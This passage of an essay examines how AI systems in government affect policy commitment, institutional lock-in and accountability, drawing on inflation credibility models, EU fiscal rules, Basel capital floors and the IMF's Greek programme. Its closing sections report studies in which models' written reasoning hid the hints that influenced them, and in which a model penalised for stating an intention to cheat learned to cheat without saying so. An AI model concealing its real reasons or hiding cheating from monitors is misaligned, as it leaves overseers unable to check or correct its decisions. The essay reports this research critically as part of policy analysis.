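where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, and b measures how much society gains from each point of surprise. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of inflation that people did not expect. If workers and firms have already agreed wages, for example, unexpected price rises make labour cheaper and firms hire more. A surprise also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that one extra point of inflation would have cut the real value of US public debt, then around $1 trillion, by about $10 billion.

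Let b be 4. Once people have formed their expectations, each further point of inflation brings a benefit of 4, while the harm per point from a small increase equals the current inflation rate. The government therefore gains by raising inflation until it reaches 4%. But the public can do this calculation too, so it expects 4% and isn't surprised.

| Public expects | Government delivers | Harm from inflation | Effect of surprise | Total loss |
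|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 8 | −16 | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 0 | +16 | 16 |

Under discretion, where the government chooses afresh each year, the country ends up in the third row, with 4% inflation and a loss of 8. If the government could credibly promise zero inflation, the country would be in the first row, with no loss. The promise is hard to believe because the government would gain 8 by breaking it, the difference between the first two rows. A single year of zero inflation would not help either, because the loss doubles to 16 when everyone has planned for 4%.

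Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers in this position need not be "stupid or evil". Their result holds even if everyone agrees on the aims and the government knows exactly what its policies will do. The problem comes from choosing the best policy in each situation as it arises, so an AI system that did this extremely well would still produce 4% inflation.

The same difficulty affects more ambitious proposals. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) describes a thought experiment in which policymakers set a goal of reducing economic inequality and an AI system continually revises tax policy to achieve it. If the system were judged on this year's inequality, a heavy tax on existing factories might score well, because it would come too late to stop their owners from building them. Investors who saw this coming would build fewer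 factories. Kydland and Prescott observed that even workers who controlled the government might rationally want a constitution that stopped them from expropriating capitalists, because they would earn higher wages if capitalists felt safe enough to invest.

Reputation can partly substitute for a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that creates surprise inflation loses the public's trust for one year, during which everyone expects 4% inflation. If the government gives next year 90% of the weight it gives this one, breaking a promise of zero inflation gains it 8 units now and loses it 7.2 next year, after weighting. A promise of zero is therefore not credible, and the lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is about 0.2%. If it gives next year only half the weight, perhaps because it expects to lose an election, that minimum rises to about 1.3%.

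Economists have disputed how much of this describes real central banks. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that a central bank can understand the trap and choose not to create surprise inflation, without any special device to bind it. Debelle and Fischer found it puzzling that the Bundesbank, supposedly the most credible of central banks, had presided over two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation low. If people had fully believed its promises, lowering inflation should have put fewer people out of work. They also thought the research had not established that more independence is always better.

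*Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* argues that the theory encouraged governments to maximise central bankers' freedom of action while ignoring the risks. This is a serious objection, because Kydland and Prescott argued for rules, and giving an independent committee a vague mandate only transfers discretion from politicians to officials.

### Friedman's computer

The economist Milton Friedman also wanted to take discretion away from officials. "We don't need a Fed," he told an interviewer for the Cato Institute shortly before 2000. For many years he had favoured replacing the Federal Reserve with a computer that would add the same number of paper dollars to the money supply every month.

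In one of his last interviews, quoted by Mankiw (2007) in *Mac or PC?*, Friedman still suggested that a computer might increase the quantity of money by 3% to 5% a year. He accepted that a wise and talented manager would occasionally do better than a fixed rate, but he thought this would be rare and that the computer would prevent disasters like the one in the 1930s. He also objected to a group of unelected people having the power to cause a depression.

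Friedman's proposal only superficially resembles AI-run governance, because his computer would have followed a rule simple enough for a clerk to apply with a pocket calculator. The rule's appeal was that anyone could check whether it had been followed. Kydland and Prescott likewise preferred rules simple enough for the public to notice when a policymaker departed from them. An AI system that weighs thousands of variables before setting an interest rate might make better decisions than a fixed rule, but citizens could not easily tell whether it was responding sensibly to new data or breaking an earlier commitment.

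Friedman said that even the simple computer needs somebody to program it. He proposed to measure money "let us say, by M2", a statistic that includes cash, current accounts and most ordinary savings. Central banks that tried to control the money supply in the 1970s and 1980s found that its relation to spending shifted as banks offered new kinds of account. Most gave up, but a computer with a fixed target would have kept pursuing it. If an official could have changed the target when the statistics stopped making sense, the public would have had to trust that official, and Friedman wanted to make such trust unnecessary.

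Central banks now use AI for much more modest tasks. Euronews (2026) reports that since the end of 2022 the ECB has used a machine-learning model with about 60 indicators to help prepare its monetary policy decisions. In two quarters of 2025, the model correctly indicated that core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as energy, might exceed the official projections. Inflation was then about 0.2 percentage points above them. Two correct results are a short record, and the model's output is advisory, so the Governing Council still makes the decisions and is not bound by it.

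### A promise that the government can retrain

Suppose a government lets an AI system trained to deliver zero inflation set interest rates, but keeps the power to retrain it. If the public expects zero inflation, the government can still reduce its loss by 8 by retraining the system to produce 4%. The promise of zero inflation is therefore credible only if the retraining itself would add more than 8 to that loss. The added loss can come from expense, delay and public anger.

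Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the general method, which international relations scholars call tying hands. A government arranges to lose more than it would gain if it breaks its word. They examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, a case in which the gains from cheating might be enormous. The same condition applies in monetary policy, where the gains are smaller.

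A penalty that is too low may be worse than none. If retraining costs 5, the public knows that the government will still come out ahead by 3 if it retrains, so people expect 4% inflation. Once they expect 4%, leaving the system alone means a loss of 16, while retraining it means a loss of 8 plus the cost of 5. The government retrains, and the country loses 13 that year, compared with 8 if it had never bought the system.

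Concern for reputation reduces the penalty needed. A government that values next year at 90% of this year already loses 7.2 from broken trust, so the penalty for retraining needs to be only 0.8. If it values next year at 25% of this year, the penalty has to be 6. The safeguard therefore needs to be strongest for governments that expect to leave office soon, which are also the most likely to give little weight to long-term damage when they design it.

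A very high penalty can also prevent a government from responding to a crisis. Suppose an unforeseen crisis raises b to 8, so that the government would gain 32 from surprise inflation. With a retraining cost of 10, the government keeps its promise in ordinary years and breaks it in the crisis, for a net gain of 22. With a retraining cost of 100, it would keep its promise even in the crisis. Some central bank laws allow overrides but restrict them. The UK Treasury, for example, can give the Bank of England instructions on monetary policy for a limited period in extreme economic circumstances. But legislators have to set the penalty for an override before they know what the crisis will be.

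It is also unclear why retraining an AI system would be difficult. A ministry may be able to change a system's behaviour by editing a page of instructions. Parliament could make this harder by requiring a public vote first, but then the commitment would come from the law, which could protect a committee of economists in the same way. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* makes this objection to contracts between governments and central banks. A government that wants inflation can decline to enforce the contract, so the contract only moves the temptation to inflate from the central bank to the government.

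An AI system could bind a government further if it were technically difficult to alter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might serve as commitment devices because they can act on conditions too complex to write into a contract. It also warns that such commitments can backfire by leaving people with no recourse when the stakes are high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI will allow binding commitments of indefinite length. Such commitments would solve the government's credibility problem, but voters who later wanted a different inflation target would face the same barrier as a minister who wanted to cheat, because the system would have no obvious way to distinguish a legitimate change of mind from a broken promise.

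### The EU's output gap

Inflation is at least something that statisticians can measure. The European Union tied its governments' budgets to a number that nobody can observe.

Countries that share a currency risk having to deal with the consequences if one of them borrows too much. The EU treaties therefore set reference values of 3% of GDP for a government's annual deficit and 60% for its debt. A flat limit on deficits is harsh in a recession, when tax receipts fall and benefit spending rises without any change in policy. To account for this, the EU increasingly relied on the structural deficit, an estimate of what the deficit would be if the economy were operating normally. In the Fiscal Compact of 2012, a separate treaty, most member states agreed to limit their structural deficits to 0.5% of GDP, with more room for countries with low debt.

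To estimate the structural deficit, officials first have to estimate potential output, which is roughly what an economy can produce without causing inflation to rise. The output gap is the percentage by which actual output exceeds potential, so it is negative in a slump. The European Commission estimates potential output from the stock of capital, the available labour and the trend in productivity, using a method that the member states' finance ministers endorsed in 2002. It then adjusts the deficit for the gap. Leaving aside one-off items,

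structural deficit = actual deficit + (semi-elasticity × output gap).

The semi-elasticity measures how strongly the budget responds to the economy, and a typical value is 0.5. Suppose a country has a deficit of 3% of GDP and an estimated output gap of −4%. Its structural deficit is 3 − (0.5 × 4), or 1%. If the Commission's economists then revise their estimate of the gap to −1%, the structural deficit becomes 3 − (0.5 × 1), or 2.5%, even though government spending, output and unemployment have not changed. Under the usual requirement to improve the structural balance by half a point a year, the country now needs four years instead of one to reach the limit of 0.5%. In an economy of €400 billion, the revision adds €6 billion to the adjustment.

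In 2007 the Commission estimated that Spain and Ireland were operating close to potential, but it later made large revisions to its estimates for that year, which then showed both economies overheating. After the crash it may have made the opposite error and underestimated potential output. Its method infers the normal rate of unemployment partly from recent unemployment, so a long slump makes high unemployment look normal. At the worst point of Spain's crisis, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, the estimated normal rate was above 20%. A smaller estimated gap between actual and potential output implies a larger structural deficit, which calls for more budget cuts. Cuts in a slump can lower output further and feed into the next estimate.

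In 2019 Robin Brooks, then chief economist at the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, began what he called a campaign against nonsense output gaps. One of his main examples was Italy, where the official estimate showed almost no slack although unemployment was around 10%. Economists at the Commission replied that Italy's weak growth had deep causes that spending would not fix, and that other institutions' methods gave broadly similar results. The first argument had some merit, since Italy had grown slowly long before the crisis. The second was weaker, because the institutions used similar methods, which may share a mistake. The size of the gap would remain uncertain years later, but governments had to set budgets in the meantime.

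The rules were also less binding than this account might suggest. The EU has never fined a government for an excessive deficit. It came close with Spain and Portugal in 2016, but the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, set both fines at zero. The estimates, which few voters had heard of, still had considerable influence, mostly because they led to recommendations that put pressure on finance ministries.

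The EU reformed the rules in April 2024. Governments now agree a path for net expenditure over four or five years. Net expenditure excludes interest payments, the cyclical part of unemployment benefits and some other items that a finance minister cannot control from year to year. The Commission still uses estimates of potential output and structural balances to calculate the path, but a new estimate of the output gap no longer changes the yearly target by itself. The reform kept the 3% and 60% reference values. In 2025 the Council activated an escape clause for more than half of the member states, allowing them to exceed their paths by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for up to four years to pay for defence.

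The treaty values survived the dispute, but the reform changed how the underlying estimate of potential output was used. An AI system might produce a better estimate. But if a law required budget cuts whenever the system's estimate crossed a threshold, a software update could change a country's fiscal policy overnight.

### Banks' own models and the Basel floor

The Basel Committee, whose standards for bank regulation have no legal force of their own, gave models a more direct role. Its rules require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The amount depends on risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, large banks could, with their supervisors' permission, calculate the risk weights for loans with their own statistical models. The banks had better data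 than the regulators, and a single table of weights treated very different borrowers alike.

The banks also stood to gain from lower risk weights, which let them lend more with the same capital. In 2013 the Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical borrowers. Differences between the models alone could have moved a bank's reported capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%, though most banks were within one point of the benchmark. In a wider comparison of banks' actual risk weights, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to real differences in the riskiness of their loans. The models were therefore informative, but investors could not tell how much of a bank's capital ratio came from prudent lending rather than from a model that underestimated risk.

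In December 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard weights. Suppose the standard weights give a bank £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give £50 billion. At a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need £8 billion of capital under the standard weights and £4 billion under its models. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to £72.5 billion and its requirement to £5.8 billion. If its models gave £80 billion instead, it would need £6.4 billion with or without the floor.

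The correction was slow. The comparison of banks' assessments was published nine years after Basel II, and agreement on the floor took another four. The Committee planned to phase in the floor from 2022, then postponed the start by a year because of the pandemic. The EU began applying it in 2025 at 50% and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, 26 years after the Committee first accepted the banks' models for this purpose. Some special treatment will last until the end of 2032. American regulators proposed their version in 2023 and went back to redraft it after fierce opposition from the banks. By then the banks had built departments, data systems and business plans around their models, so they had good reason to defend them.

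The Committee had two advantages that a government using AI might lack. It could compare 32 sets of answers to the same question, and the disagreement between them revealed the problem. If every ministry used the same AI system, the answers might agree and still be wrong. Regulators had also kept the standard weights, so they could compare the models with them and base the floor on them. A government that stopped calculating taxes or benefits the old way once it adopted an AI system would have no such benchmark.

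### Who can change the system

Treaties and AI systems resist change for different reasons. The lock-in created by treaties is deliberate and easy to see. Amending the EU's treaties requires every member state to agree and then ratify the change, so one parliament can stop it. The WTO has a similar consensus rule, which lets a single member block the appointment of judges.

With AI systems, more of the resistance to reversal is likely to build up without anyone planning it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that technologies often become entrenched less through technical superiority than through sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with other users. The Basel models fit that description fairly well. A tax office could come to depend on AI gradually. It buys a system to select returns for audit, then stops training new inspectors because the system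 does their work, and ten years later the last people who know how to select returns by hand retire. The office is still allowed to switch the system off, but it would collect much less tax if it did.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, argues that once human institutions have lost enough capacity, restoring it would mean competing for money with highly optimised AI systems, and that rational institutions would decline to pay. The last step seems too strong, because governments can pay for spare capacity when they take a danger seriously, as they do with peacetime armies and stocks of vaccine they hope never to use. But they often neglect such capacity, and a team of inspectors who duplicate the software's work would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

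Contracts can have a similar effect. According to SUERF's *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, central banks count dependence on external providers among the main challenges of using generative AI. Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* reports a survey by the Bank for International Settlements in which OpenAI's models were the most popular among central banks. Popularity does not prove dependence, since a bank that uses a chatbot only to summarise documents could replace it quickly. A bank whose forecasting, supervision and payment systems all relied on one company's model would find it much harder to switch, which would give the company more bargaining power when the contract came up for renewal.

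Officials may also lose the ability to notice when they should intervene. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in a model of people and their AI assistants. An assistant that matches its user's preferences earns trust, the user relies on it more, and its influence then holds the user to the preferences it first learned. The paper concludes that human control requires both the power to override an AI system and the ability to notice when to use it. The model covers personal assistants, whereas a government department has auditors and political opponents that an individual user lacks, though auditors would not help much if they used the same AI system to check its work.

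The most durable form of lock-in would come from goals fixed in an AI system's training. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers might do this with artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks. They would train the system to enforce a constitution and give it the power to do so. They would also store copies in several places and later reload the original to check that its successors had kept the same goals. No existing government works like this, and the proposal assumes that developers could reliably instil a goal.

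People reinterpret the texts they administer, including written constitutions. In 2021, for example, the ECB adopted a symmetric 2% target, which treats inflation below 2% as just as undesirable as inflation above it, without any amendment to the treaty. This was democratically questionable, but it let policy adapt. An AI system that regularly compared itself with its original version, if that were possible, would prevent legitimate reinterpretation as well as abuse.

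Software is usually much easier to change than a treaty. A minister who dislikes an AI system's decisions can have its instructions rewritten in an afternoon, whereas a minister who dislikes the ECB's mandate needs the consent of every other member state. This is a good reason not to assume that AI-run governance will repeat the experience of the euro. On present evidence, governments could probably withdraw most of the systems they use within months, at some expense. But because these systems are so easy to change, they are a poor way for a government to commit itself to a policy. It cannot credibly assure investors that nobody can tamper with an AI system while telling voters that the system is simple to correct.

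How easily the system can be changed also depends on who wants to change it. The minister may be able to rewrite its instructions without parliament knowing what they say. The supplier may be able to replace the underlying model, leaving the ministry to accept the new version or stop using the product. A benefit claimant who thinks the system weighs disability wrongly cannot change it, however often others do, and may not know whom to ask.

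Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that took effect only after two years, except in emergencies. A parliament could similarly require every proposed change to an AI system's instructions to be published and delayed before taking effect. The delay would discourage surprise changes and give opponents time to organise. It would work only if the supplier's contract also barred changes to the model during the waiting period, and if the ministry using the system still employed people who could detect such changes.

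## Holding an unelected decision-maker to account

Publishing a change to an AI system's instructions shows people what changed, but it does not make anyone defend the change. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, would call this transparency, which is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Parliaments, courts, auditors and even journalists can serve as forums.

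The surveyor who looks after the shared roof discloses her conduct by sending the owners her invoices. She explains it when their annual meeting asks why she replaced slates that looked sound. She may face consequences if the owners can withhold her fee or appoint someone else. They need not do either, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. Without that possibility, she is just supplying information. The consequences can be as informal as a damaged reputation, and they need not come from the forum she answers to. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can still publish findings that lead a parliament to act.

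Consultation differs from accountability because it comes before the decision. Asking a building's owners whether they prefer slate or tile may lead to a better roof, but the surveyor who asks has not yet done anything to answer for.

### Who may demand an account

The people who empower an international body are often different from those who live with its decisions. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) therefore describes two models of accountability. In the delegation model, those with power answer to whoever entrusted them with it. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect.

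The two models can lead to opposite judgements of the same event. When senior World Bank officials such as Joseph Stiglitz, its former chief economist, severely antagonised the US government, they had to resign. Under the delegation model, this is how the system should work, since the United States is one of the Bank's main funders. The resignations are harder to reconcile with the Bank's own talk of "empowerment" for the poor. The IMF has a similar problem. It demands reforms because the governments whose money it lends want it to take only reasonable risks, but people in the borrowing countries want it to answer for what those reforms do to them.

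The participation model has obvious moral appeal, but it is hard to say who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that anyone who buys petrol would be entitled to join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. There is also no global public that could take part as a national electorate does. Grant and Keohane argue that international organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, because member governments can restrict their powers, cut their funds or remove their leaders.

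This is fair, but it is little comfort to a Greek pensioner. She can vote against the Greek government, but that government shares one seat on the IMF's Executive Board with Italy and several other countries.

A democratic government that uses an AI system at home is easier to hold to account, because the people who gave it power are also the people it governs, and they can judge it in elections. But the company that supplies the system answers to the ministry under a contract, and benefit claimants are not party to that contract.

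### Hearings, minutes, evaluators and courts

The president of the ECB appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year. Its members can ask her about any decision, but they cannot dismiss her or tell her what to do. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the bank's Executive Board, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and only if the bank itself asks it to. The president therefore discloses and explains decisions at the hearings, but faces little consequence there beyond embarrassment.

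Institutions differ in how much their published records reveal. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its committee voted on interest rates, so an outsider can work out whose judgement was poor. The ECB publishes an account of the discussion without names, partly to protect national governors from pressure at home. The IMF releases some records only after a long delay. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) drew on documents due to become public three or five years after their date of issue, and in some cases perhaps 20.

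The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office is itself a means of holding the Fund to account. It evaluates the Fund's work and reports to the Executive Board instead of to the managers whose work it examines, but it can only recommend changes.

Courts can do more, provided they can hear the case. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), fishermen and farmers from Gujarat, India, sued the World Bank's private-sector lending arm in Washington over a coal-fired power station that they said had damaged their water, air and fisheries. The lender had put $450 million into the project, and its internal watchdog had already criticised its supervision. The lender claimed complete immunity, but the US Supreme Court rejected that claim 7–1. The Court held that a 1945 US law gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people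 can sue over some commercial activities.

The villagers still lost, because lower courts later decided that their complaint concerned conduct in India rather than commercial activity in the United States. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The ruling also does not affect the IMF, whose founding treaty gives it immunity from every form of judicial process unless it waives that immunity. Greeks who lost their jobs during the IMF's programme therefore could not have sued the Fund over its forecasts.

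### The IMF in Greece

In May 2010 the IMF and the governments of the euro area agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. The IMF's share was €30 billion, its largest loan ever relative to a member's quota, or financial stake in the IMF. In return, Greece promised to cut its budget deficit sharply. The IMF designed and monitored the programme with the European Commission and the European Central Bank, and the three became known as the Troika.

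The programme projected that Greek output would fall by 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, but it fell by 17%. Unemployment in 2012 was 25%, against a projected 15%. Greece had cut its deficit, excluding interest payments, slightly faster than planned, so a refusal to tighten the budget does not explain the forecast's failure.

These figures come from the IMF's *Greece* (2013), an evaluation by the Fund's own staff. It attributes part of the error to the fiscal multiplier, which measures how much output falls when a government raises taxes or cuts spending by 1% of GDP. The programme assumed a multiplier of 0.5, and later versions assumed 1. As a rough check, Greece tightened its budget by about 13% of GDP during the programme, after adjusting for the slump. That would reduce output by 6.5% with a multiplier of 0.5 and by 13% with a multiplier of 1. The 6.5-point difference is a little over half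 of the 11.5-point gap between projection and outcome. The calculation is crude, partly because the adjustment for the slump relies on an estimate of potential output, which has its own problems.

The evaluators also blamed stalled structural reforms, which failed to attract the private investment expected of them, and European politicians' talk of a Greek exit from the euro, which damaged confidence. They added in the Fund's defence that private forecasters had done no better. In May 2010 the average private forecast was for Greek output to shrink by 1.6% in 2011, while the Fund expected a fall of 2.6%.

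The mistake affected policy. The Fund largely kept its original growth projections until December 2011. When the first round of measures was not enough to meet the deficit targets, the government adopted more, and the Troika did not relax the targets until that December. Relaxing them earlier would have required more loans, which the euro area governments were reluctant to provide.

### Finding the error

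The best-known evidence of a wider mistake came from the Fund's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, and his colleague Daniel Leigh. *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), which they first published in a short version in October 2012, examined the Fund's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies. For each economy, they compared the budget tightening planned for 2010 and 2011 with the error in the growth forecast for those two years. If the forecasters had judged the effects of austerity correctly, the two should have been unrelated.

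Instead, the countries that planned the most fiscal tightening fell furthest short of their growth forecasts. The coefficient was −1.095, so an economy that planned to tighten by 3% of GDP did about 3.3 percentage points worse, relative to its forecast, than one that planned no tightening. Its expected shortfall against its own forecast was about 2.5 points, because the fitted line has economies with no planned tightening beating their forecasts by about 0.8 points. Blanchard and Leigh concluded that the multipliers implicit in the forecasts had been too low by about 1 on average.

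The *Financial Times* objected that the result might depend on a few extreme cases. Without Germany and Greece, which had the largest planned changes in policy, the coefficient shrank to −0.776 but remained statistically significant. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that makes its own forecasts, also thought the result depended on Greece. Its alternative explanation was that forecasters had wrongly expected the euro crisis to fade and governments' borrowing costs to fall.

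This second objection is harder to dismiss. The countries under most pressure to cut their deficits were also the most exposed to a worsening crisis, so errors from misjudging the crisis could be mistaken for errors about the effects of austerity. Blanchard and Leigh got similar results when they controlled for each country's initial debts and banking risks, but those controls may not capture what happened afterwards.

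The Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, the CPB, repeated the analysis with revised growth figures. It found a coefficient of −1.311 for 2010–11, and coefficients close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15. Either forecasters had learned from the mistake, or multipliers had fallen as the crisis eased. Blanchard and Leigh warned that their result was an average, and that it did not show governments should have avoided austerity altogether.

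The error came to light partly because the Fund had kept dated forecasts and let its chief economist criticise them in public. He and Leigh also posted their data and code so others could check the work. Even so, economists still disagreed years later about what the mistake had been.

### Explaining it, and paying for it

The Fund's rules required an evaluation of the Greek loan within a year of the programme's end. The programme ended in March 2012, and the staff completed the evaluation in May 2013, about two months late. They were frank about the forecasts but judged the programme necessary and its policies broadly correct. They wrote that restructuring Greece's debt at the start would have been better for Greece, and that the euro area governments had ruled this out.

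The evaluation also describes how the Executive Board got around one of the Fund's own rules. A loan of this size required a high probability that the borrower's debt was sustainable, which staff could not confirm. So at the meeting where it approved the loan, the Board added an exception for cases in which a default might spread to other countries.

Three years later, the Independent Evaluation Office was more critical of how the Fund had made its decisions. It found that the Board had played only a limited supervisory role and that the Fund had followed its policy of involving the Board early "only in a perfunctory manner". Working within the Troika had exposed the staff's technical judgements to possible political pressure. Some documents on sensitive matters had bypassed the usual channels, and it was unclear what the evaluators were allowed to examine. *IMF “rebuked” over role in Troika*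 (2016), by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for reform of the Fund, reports that a former Greek finance minister called the evaluation a "brutal assessment".

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office nevertheless says that it did not aim to judge the merits of the decisions. It also examined only the Fund, although the Commission and the ECB had helped shape the programme. According to the staff evaluation, the Troika had no clear division of labour, and its members tended to settle their differences, including large ones about growth, before they met the Greek government. Each could later blame the others for an unpopular decision.

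The Managing Director welcomed the report in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office's Report* (2016), and the Board gave the report's five recommendations full or qualified support. These concerned procedures, such as limiting political intervention in technical analysis. The Board had already abolished the exception for large loans in January 2016. None of these measures penalized a particular official. The Managing Director who led the IMF when it made the original loan had left in 2011 for unrelated reasons.

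The Greek government that signed the programme resigned in November 2011, and Greeks bore the unemployment and the cuts in wages and pensions. The IMF acknowledged in *Greece* (2017), its evaluation of the second programme, that adjustment had come "at a high cost to society".

By the standards of the delegation model, the IMF may have been too accountable to its principals. Euro area governments held a large share of the votes on its Board, provided most of the money for Greece, and had banks at home that would lose heavily if Greece or its neighbours defaulted. They had leverage over the Fund that the Greeks who lost their jobs lacked.

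### The same instruments with an AI system

Suppose an AI system had made the Greek forecast. A parliamentary committee could question it, but its fluent answers would be newly generated, and the system might have no access to whatever had produced the original forecast. The committee could instead summon the minister, who might be able to say only that the system had a good record. A hearing would be useful only if the ministry employed somebody who understood the forecast well enough to defend it.

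With an AI system, logs would replace minutes. Logs can be far more complete than any account of a central bank meeting, but they can also be too long for anyone to read.

Internal evaluation could improve considerably. A ministry that stored every AI forecast could repeat Blanchard and Leigh's test each year, without waiting for a crisis. The evaluators would still need independence and access, which the Fund's evaluators sometimes found hard to get, and the AI supplier's contract might restrict what they could inspect.

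A claimant could sue the ministry, since using software to make a decision does not exempt it from legal challenge. But if the supplier can withhold the system's workings as a trade secret, the claimant may have little on which to base a case.

The main difference is that an AI system has no career or reputation to protect. Retraining it may prevent further errors, as doubling the multiplier did in later Greek programmes, but it does not hold anyone accountable for errors already made. Consequences deter only if they fall on people, and it is difficult to decide whom to blame for an automated error.

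### Lessons from administrative law

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo (2025) draws five lessons, which he calls preliminary, from American administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts overseeing them. He is mainly interested in letting AI systems help govern AI, for example by proposing the level of risk at which a company must test a model thoroughly, but his lessons apply more widely. He accepts that administrative law will often fit AI badly.

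He argues that the law can balance an agency's freedom to do its job against the risk that it will pursue the wrong aims, and that relying on someone else's expertise is sometimes sensible. He also wants the public to take part, as when American agencies publish a draft rule and must consider comments on it. People affected by a decision often know things the decision-maker doesn't, and an AI system could be required to address their comments too. His other two lessons, about limited mandates and procedural checks, are more demanding.

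Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a very important question. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI systems, with some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, reserved for humans or closely supervised by them. The "intelligible principle" standard may be too lax to copy, since American courts have accepted instructions as vague as acting in the public interest. An instruction to reduce poverty without unduly harming growth would probably pass, but it would leave an AI system to decide how much income the country should give up to keep one person out of poverty.

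The procedural checks are more promising, because they let a court review a decision that it could not have made itself. The *State Farm* case of 1983 concerned a US agency that had dropped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it thought drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court found that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the justices could notice without knowing much about car safety.

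A reviewer with no training in economics could have questioned the Greek forecast in the same way. Staff recognised that Greece could not devalue its currency and that its economy was relatively closed, both of which would concentrate the effects of austerity at home. They assumed a multiplier of 0.5 anyway. The reviewer could have asked why and sent the forecast back if the record contained no answer. The multiplier might still have been wrong, but someone would have had to defend it in 2010 instead of 2013.

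### Whether stated reasons are the true ones

This kind of review depends on the agency giving its actual reasons. Caputo notes that American law does not let an agency defend itself with a plausible justification it thought of later. In 2019, for instance, the Supreme Court blocked a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary said the justice department needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the record also contained other evidence, which showed the justices that he had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards.

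Many AI systems now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Caputo suggests that monitoring this text, together with methods for examining a model's internal workings, could give a fuller guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies offer. That would be true if the text reliably showed why the system reached its answer.

Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, the models usually did not mention it. A ministry relying on such a system might receive a plausible explanation based on an applicant's savings when her surname had changed the decision.

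Other experiments since 2025 have been more encouraging. When a model can do a task only by working through it in writing, the text tends to reveal much more, and models have difficulty hiding what they are doing. Stated reasons may therefore be more trustworthy for a long economic forecast than for a quick decision on a benefit claim, but governments are likely to automate many more benefit decisions than forecasts. Training can also make the text less reliable. OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing about it. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, whose paper Caputo cites in support of monitoring, call the opportunity to monitor models this way "fragile".

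Officials are not always candid either, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. But an official who gives a false reason has usually left emails and talked to colleagues, which gives a court evidence to check the reason against, and the official can be punished for lying under oath. Courts need some other evidence to check an AI system's reasons.

### Running the decision again

For a few pence, a reviewer may be able to gather such evidence by restoring an AI system to its state before a decision, giving it the same file and asking it to decide again. Human government has no equivalent, because a court cannot return an official to the time of her decision or erase her memory of the case.

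Suppose a system has refused a woman's application for disability benefit. A tribunal runs the same file through the system 200 times and gets 130 refusals (65%). It then changes only her place of birth and gets 90 refusals (45%) in another 200 runs. Chance alone would seldom produce even half that difference, so her birthplace affected the decision, even if the system's written reasons cited her savings. The system also approved the unaltered file about one time in three, so her refusal was partly due to chance.

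Researchers do something similar with people when they send employers or officials matching applications under different names. This can show discrimination on average across many people's decisions, but it can't show what happened in one woman's case. Caputo makes the related point that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people.

The tribunal would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, and every document it used to rerun the decision. Suppliers withdraw old models, so the ministry's contract would have to require the supplier to keep a copy for as long as anyone could appeal. A system that had searched the web or exchanged messages with other systems would be harder to rerun, because those sources would have changed. Changing one fact in the rerun can also miss discrimination that works through another. The woman's postcode and the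 language of her school certificate might reveal her origins even if the form gave a different birthplace.

Rerunning also creates an opportunity for abuse. An official who wants to refuse the claim can run the file until the system refuses it, then delete the approvals. The written reasons would look respectable, even though the claim was refused because the official kept trying. The log therefore has to record every run, and the official must not be able to edit it.

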